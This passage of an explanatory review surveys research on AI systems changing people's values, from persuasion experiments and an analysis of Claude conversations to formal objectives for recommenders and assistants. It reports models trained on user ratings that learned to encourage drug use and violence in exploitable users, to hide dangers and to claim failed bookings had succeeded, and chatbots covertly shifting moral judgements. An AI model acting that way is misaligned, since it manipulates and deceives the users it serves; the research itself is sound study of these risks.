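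The claim that blocking a change is a harm also needs an argument, since George may be happy with his present interests. Ammann asks readers to imagine a society that systematically or arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing aspirations like Daniel's attempt to appreciate jazz. Most people would call it authoritarian. It would violate both Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as protection from arbitrary power and Charles Taylor's idea of freedom as the ability to shape one's own life. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

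A hobby recommender is far from creating such a society, because George can ignore it and ask a friend. The argument is stronger if similar systems advise most people on most of their choices, because then few of George's friends will have found their interests without one.

### Experiments on persuasion

Most experiments on AI influence measure beliefs and opinions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experimental settings. In one experiment with 2,190 people, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. In another, with almost 77,000 people, conversations shifted opinions on policy issues by 12 points. As of February 2026, however, Bengio, Clare and colleagues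 found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or effective in the real world, where reaching people costs money and they also hear opposing views. These results do not establish a change in values, since people can give up a conspiracy theory or change their minds about a tax because they have learned something about the facts.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot followed hidden instructions to shift the rating while discussing the act. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant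 preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for a stricter view if a participant's first rating was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above 5. Among the 26 returning participants who experienced both, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.49 to 7.10 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97. Among all 47 participants, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and was 6.81 two weeks later. The average hardly changed after neutral chats.

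Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, its effect could be confused with regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. The steady average after neutral chats does not rule this out, because high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up would cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore analysed high and low ratings separately. Neither group changed significantly over a five-minute neutral chat, so regression does not explain the immediate effect of persuasion.

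The two-week result is less certain. Over the two weeks, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, and low ones appeared to rise. Teng and colleagues argue that persuasion lasted, since the ratings the chatbot had lowered did not move back up. But they do not compare the change from first rating to last with the change in similar ratings that the chatbot left alone. Some of the difference between the two sets of ratings may have disappeared as the other ratings also moved towards the middle. They also say that the effect grew stronger, although the averages did not change significantly between the second and third ratings.

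The neutral chats were also about different topics. Thinking about both sides of an act for five minutes might moderate an extreme rating even without persuasion, and a chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side would have tested this. Participants rated both chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they were unaware of the persuasion. The ratings are weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to change their mind and still like them. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, so the experiment shows what an operator could do on purpose, which may differ from what happens in ordinary use.

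Despite the paper's title, participants judged particular acts. Someone might judge the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressures of the job, and still care about fairness just as much. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought people deserved, which also suggests that the change was narrow.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas and, after each one, complete a questionnaire about which values mattered most to them. Before writing about the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The others instead read a fixed set of considerations written by AI.

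Those who had a conversation gave more weight to personal interests, relative to values that concern other people, than those who only read. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and came mainly from values about personal success and status. It had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. So the conversations seem to have changed which values were on people's minds, with little effect on their long-term values. That could still matter to someone deciding the same afternoon whether to take a job in another city. The experiment was too short to show whether daily conversations would add up to a lasting change. It also didn't include anyone discussing a dilemma with another person, which might have had the same effect.

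### Real conversations and the ratings users give

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar influence in ordinary use. Working mainly at Anthropic, they used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users handing their moral judgements over to Claude, which creates an opportunity for its values to override theirs. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. In one group of these, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong in a romantic relationship. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users what to do, without helping them work out what they valued in a relationship. Users in such conversations nearly always asked for a verdict and rarely disputed it.

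Handing over a judgement does not show that anyone's values changed. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs of actual harm, such as regret. They found evidence of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of users acting against their own values in 0.018%, but no clear case of distorted value judgements. They warn that this is not evidence that none occurred, because their method detects such a case only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely, like Alice, who is content with her fast food, would be especially unlikely to complain.

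In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. But approval was well below average when the classifiers detected that a value judgement had actually been distorted, probably because those users often expressed regret.

Such ratings become a problem if a company trains its AI to maximise them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to identify them from what it knew of their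 character and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Another of their simulations illustrates the rewarded influence that Carroll had described to Ammann. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and those who went ahead had a good time and gave the chatbot higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It learned this from conversations of only two turns, so a system does not need to plan far ahead to benefit from changing what someone does.

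Williams and colleagues call this last set-up unrealistic, and they built the simulated users' weaknesses into it. No real people took part, so the results show how a model behaves but not whether it changes anyone's values. They argue that the danger remains as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful behaviour. Such behaviour was also hard to remove. The model had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second AI to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips.

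Instead of training on raw ratings, many companies use a preference model, a separate system that learns to score responses as human judges would. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over users' judgements and decisions. Choosing the responses the preference model scored highest did not make Claude much more or less likely to do so.

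## What happens when changing values are written into an AI's objective

Williams and colleagues trained their models on ratings from simulated users, although the models could change those users. Carroll and colleagues ask what developers could have an AI maximise instead if they accept from the start that its user can change.

The analysis begins with the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a machine that acts step by step. At each step, the world is in some state, the AI picks an action that leads to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Keeping the reward function fixed amounts to assuming that the person's values don't change.

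The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process of Carroll and colleagues also keeps track of the person. At any moment they are in some evaluative state, which covers whatever affects how they judge the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each evaluative state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one to another:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

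S is the set of world states, Θ the set of evaluative states and A the set of actions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score a person in evaluative state θ gives to action a moving the world from s to s′. A person in one evaluative state can also score what happens to them in another. For example, a person can decide while sober how their friends should treat them when they are drunk.

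An evaluative state includes more than a person's values. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to treat hunger or a mistaken belief as changing someone's reward function, but current methods of learning rewards from people cannot reliably distinguish these from preferences.

To say that an AI influenced someone, an observer needs to know how they would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's evaluative states would have developed had the AI done nothing. If ξ^θ is the sequence of those states and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, then a policy π influences the person when

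$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition includes influence that is a side effect, which Carroll had distinguished from rewarded influence when replying to Ammann. For example, an objective that rewarded an AI only for behaving randomly would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

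Inaction is easy to define for a chatbot, which can stay silent, but harder for a feed, which has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, though they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps or restores his original views. Bob scores the AI's actions as follows.

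| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's new values | −100 | +100 |

Bob originally wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once his values change, he wants the AI always to show it. No policy is best under both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

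One natural objective is to score each step by the values Bob holds at the time:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up its score. Over one step, doing nothing scores 10 and showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores −100. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing him one at each step scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three, the totals are 30 and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The AI therefore leaves Bob alone if its horizon is one or two steps, and converts him to conspiracy theories if it is longer.

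Carroll and colleagues consider an AI whose objective scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Suppose the person has two possible reward functions and cannot change back after switching. They prove that if the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, the AI has an influence incentive over any long enough horizon, because the initial loss does not grow while the gains keep adding up. They think recommender systems that plan ahead come close to this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants when they click.

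Accepting the result because Bob gains more than he loses means assuming that a point from the new Bob is worth as much as a point from the original Bob. If the original Bob knew how the AI added up his scores, he could report a much larger loss to prevent the conversion. The new Bob could then report a much larger gain, and neither would have a reason to stop raising his number.

This objective does worse in another example. Suppose a person gives an AI 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them, but once influenced would give 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing them. Both versions of the person prefer that the AI do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences the person, which neither version wants, because the changed person gives more points to both actions.

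### Scoring by final, initial or natural values

Developers could score every step by the values Bob ends up with, because people often judge events better in hindsight. This makes the problem worse, since the original Bob's objection no longer counts. Even over a single step, converting him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A model can get a better rating by flattering its readers or sounding authoritative.

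If the AI instead scores every step by Bob's initial values, it leaves him alone, because three steps of conspiracy theories would earn −300. But if the developers measured his values when he was already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him again if he returned to his earlier views. This is lock-in, where the AI entrenches the values a person held at the time of measurement. Measuring again at intervals may not help, because if the AI has kept Bob's values the same, he will give the same answers. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial judgements could similarly keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

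The natural shifts objective is an attempt to avoid lock-in. It scores each step by the values the person would probably have had by then without the AI:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Without the AI, the original Bob would keep his views, so the AI leaves him alone. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, inaction would restore his original views after one step, so the AI would show him conspiracy theories once and then stop. It stops only if it sticks to its plan. If it makes a new plan at every step, each plan starts from the Bob it has just influenced, so it keeps showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

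The objective also uses the values a person would have developed without AI as its standard, whether or not those values are good. If someone would have taken up gambling, the assistant scores its actions by a gambler's values, and it doesn't help anyone become better than they would have been without it.

### The reluctant poet

An AI can have a reason to change someone's values even if its objective ignores the change. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step.

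If the AI is scored by Derek's initial values, its best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as possible, even when he wants to stop. The AI gets no direct reward for changing his values, but the change comes with a life that scores highly by his initial values. The natural shifts objective has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. If the AI is scored by Derek's current values, its best policy is to leave him alone, although the same objective gave the wrong result for Bob.

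Carroll and colleagues consider the pushing undesirable but allow that readers may disagree. Some will, because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. An assistant that spared him that unhappiness would be overruling a considered choice.

They compare eight objectives in all. The remaining four are these.

| Objective | How it works | What happens to Bob | Main failure |
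|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained real-time reward | Scores by current values, but allows only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | The AI leaves him alone | Rules out welcome influence, and often everything except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Counts only the next step, by current values | The AI leaves the original Bob alone but keeps a converted Bob converted | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
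| Privileged reward | Scores everything by one set of values that the developers consider correct | Depends on the set they choose | Somebody has to choose, and the chosen values may reward changing the person, as Derek's do |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every reachable version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | The AI leaves him alone | Often allows nothing but inaction |

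Keswani and colleagues, who studied people's choices between kidney patients, suggest one way to decide which values to privilege. An AI should follow changes that lead to well-formed preferences, and could ignore answers people gave without weighing all the information in front of them. If someone's preferences are still forming, researchers should show them more cases and wait. This would help with tired study participants, but a person might weigh everything they read carefully and still become a conspiracy theorist.

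### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

Since converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, developers could try training AI systems to look less far ahead. A short horizon prevents some influence, because a system scored over one step cannot learn a strategy that takes ten steps and has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later.

Clickbait is different because it gets clicks immediately. A recommender trained to maximize only the next click will show it to anyone who still trusts the feed. The user later becomes disillusioned and scores everything lower, but this happens beyond the recommender's horizon. With a longer horizon, the system learns that ordinary news does better. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a recommender with a longer horizon could also learn to make users addicted, so a developer who removes the incentive for clickbait may create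 one for addiction.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching during that session. It made one choice at a time, but its predictions depended on the videos that would follow. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly retrains such a system on data from its latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy a long-range planner would have found. This supports part of Ammann's reply to Carroll, that a firm can optimise for long-term influence using components that are individually short-sighted.

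### Influence that every version of the person prefers

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids deciding which version of a person is right. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable version expects at least as high a total from it as from inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

The AI must choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest.

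This rule can permit an AI to influence someone's values. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to choose either. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook, and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both of these future selves and the present Taylor think that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which, so the choice could be arbitrary.

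Bob's two versions have no such common ground. The original Bob gives −100 to a step with conspiracy theories and 10 to one without, so his values rule them out even after he has become a conspiracy theorist. Inaction is the only option both versions accept. Carroll and colleagues expect the same result in many settings, and suggest that if a system cannot do anything unambiguously good, its developers should reconsider building it.

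Every version of the person that some policy could produce has a veto, including versions that only a manipulative AI would create. If an AI could turn Taylor into someone who despised all work, that version would forbid both careers. A more persuasive AI could therefore be allowed to do less, because it could produce more versions of Taylor who disagree.

### The same numbers with a different story

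Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates being left alone +10 and being nudged −100. Once energised, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana to exercise, and few would want the AI to convert Bob. Yet the two cases have the same structure and the same scores, so an objective that depends only on these can't keep the AI from converting Bob without also keeping the trainer from nudging Diana.

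An obvious objection is that the model leaves out what matters, such as the fact that exercise is good for Diana and the conspiracy theories are false. Developers could add such facts, list honest and deceptive persuasion as separate actions, or let people score being changed in a particular way, which the model does not yet let them do directly. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant for a system that affects people's hobbies, travel and politics at once.

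A formal account of legitimacy is still possible given their example, but it needs information beyond who scores what, and somebody must decide beforehand which information counts. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once developers have chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as one with a fixed reward function by including the entire history in the state. The standard mathematics can therefore handle changing values, but it can't determine which objective to use.

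### Limits on influence instead of a better score

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran assume that AI will influence people's preferences, and ask how to govern that influence. They treat alignment as a control problem, in which a system has to keep the continual development of a person's preferences within acceptable bounds.

They consider ParetoUD too cautious and attribute this to inaction, which they say always passes because it leaves the person's rewards unchanged. This explanation is not quite right, because the caution comes from the vetoes. In the 2024 model, people can change without the AI, and the AI must abandon inaction when it can do better for everyone, as in Taylor's case.

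Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Their model also tracks the person's beliefs and the design of the interaction, such as how the AI frames options. The AI maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What somebody must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a limit | How to identify the layers, and how much conflict to allow |
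| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened | When to ask, and what alternatives to compare it with |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline, at each step and in total | The baseline, the measure of distance and both limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences do not grow, on average | Which evidence counts as reliable |
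| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | How to measure options, including the ability to change one's mind |

An AI could meet the first two conditions by changing the person. Alice's assistant soothed away her worries about her health, so she endorses the result and no longer feels torn between health and fast food. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness because it relies on final values.

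Epistemic integrity would protect Bob, assuming the theories are false, and Alice if the soothing misled her about the risks. It would not apply to Finley, whose new love of jazz involved no factual mistake. Bounded influence would have to cover such cases, but it measures only how much someone's values have changed, which may be the same for Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz with a friend's encouragement, and Elsa, whose cult gave her drugs.

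The formula for bounded influence has a further problem, because it compares average preferences:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here π₀ is the baseline policy and d is a measure of distance. Suppose a system has an even chance of moving a political moderate to the far left or to the far right. Their expected position stays in the centre, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would avoid this problem, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence.

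Researchers could measure some of what these conditions require. For instance, they could score people's forecasts against events, or randomly assign people to use a system and compare their answers about their values with those of a control group. But someone must set a baseline and a limit before a measured difference can count as a violation. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. They concede that how people would have developed without intervention is an inadequate baseline where that development involves addiction or discrimination. They leave the measures, limits and baseline open, and say that these choices are partly normative. Their framework breaks the question of legitimacy into smaller questions, some of which experiments could answer, but setting the limits still requires a view about which changes are acceptable.

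### Lock-in without an influence incentive

An assistant can hold someone's values back even if it gains nothing by doing so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, builds on Kanwal and Tran's work to model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in present circumstances. Without the parts of the model that represent friends' influence and random exploration, the rules are:

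$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda (V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha (M_t - V_t) + w (E_t - V_t)$$

The assistant updates its model, M, at rate λ and pulls the user towards M with strength α, while the user learns from experience at rate w. Because M is built from the user's past values, the assistant pulls the user towards those values.

If circumstances change at a steady speed v, then the user's values eventually change at the same speed but trail behind by

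$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With v = 1 and w = 0.5, someone without an assistant trails by 2. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 increases this lag to 6. The lag shrinks if the assistant updates its model faster. The gap between the user and the assistant's model settles at v/λ, however strongly the assistant influences the user. A user who judged the assistant by how well it understood them would therefore not notice that it was holding them back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero call a similar situation a trust trap, in which people keep relying on an assistant that matches their values after both have lost touch with their circumstances.

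They conclude that an assistant should adapt the strength of its alignment, because a fixed strength can keep people from adjusting when circumstances change. But in their model, some set of values suits the circumstances best, and falling behind it counts as a loss. They say they don't intend this as an ethical prescription, and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. By the model's measure, someone who refused to go along with a society that was turning cruel would be falling behind, and an assistant that strengthened their resolve would be keeping them from adjusting.
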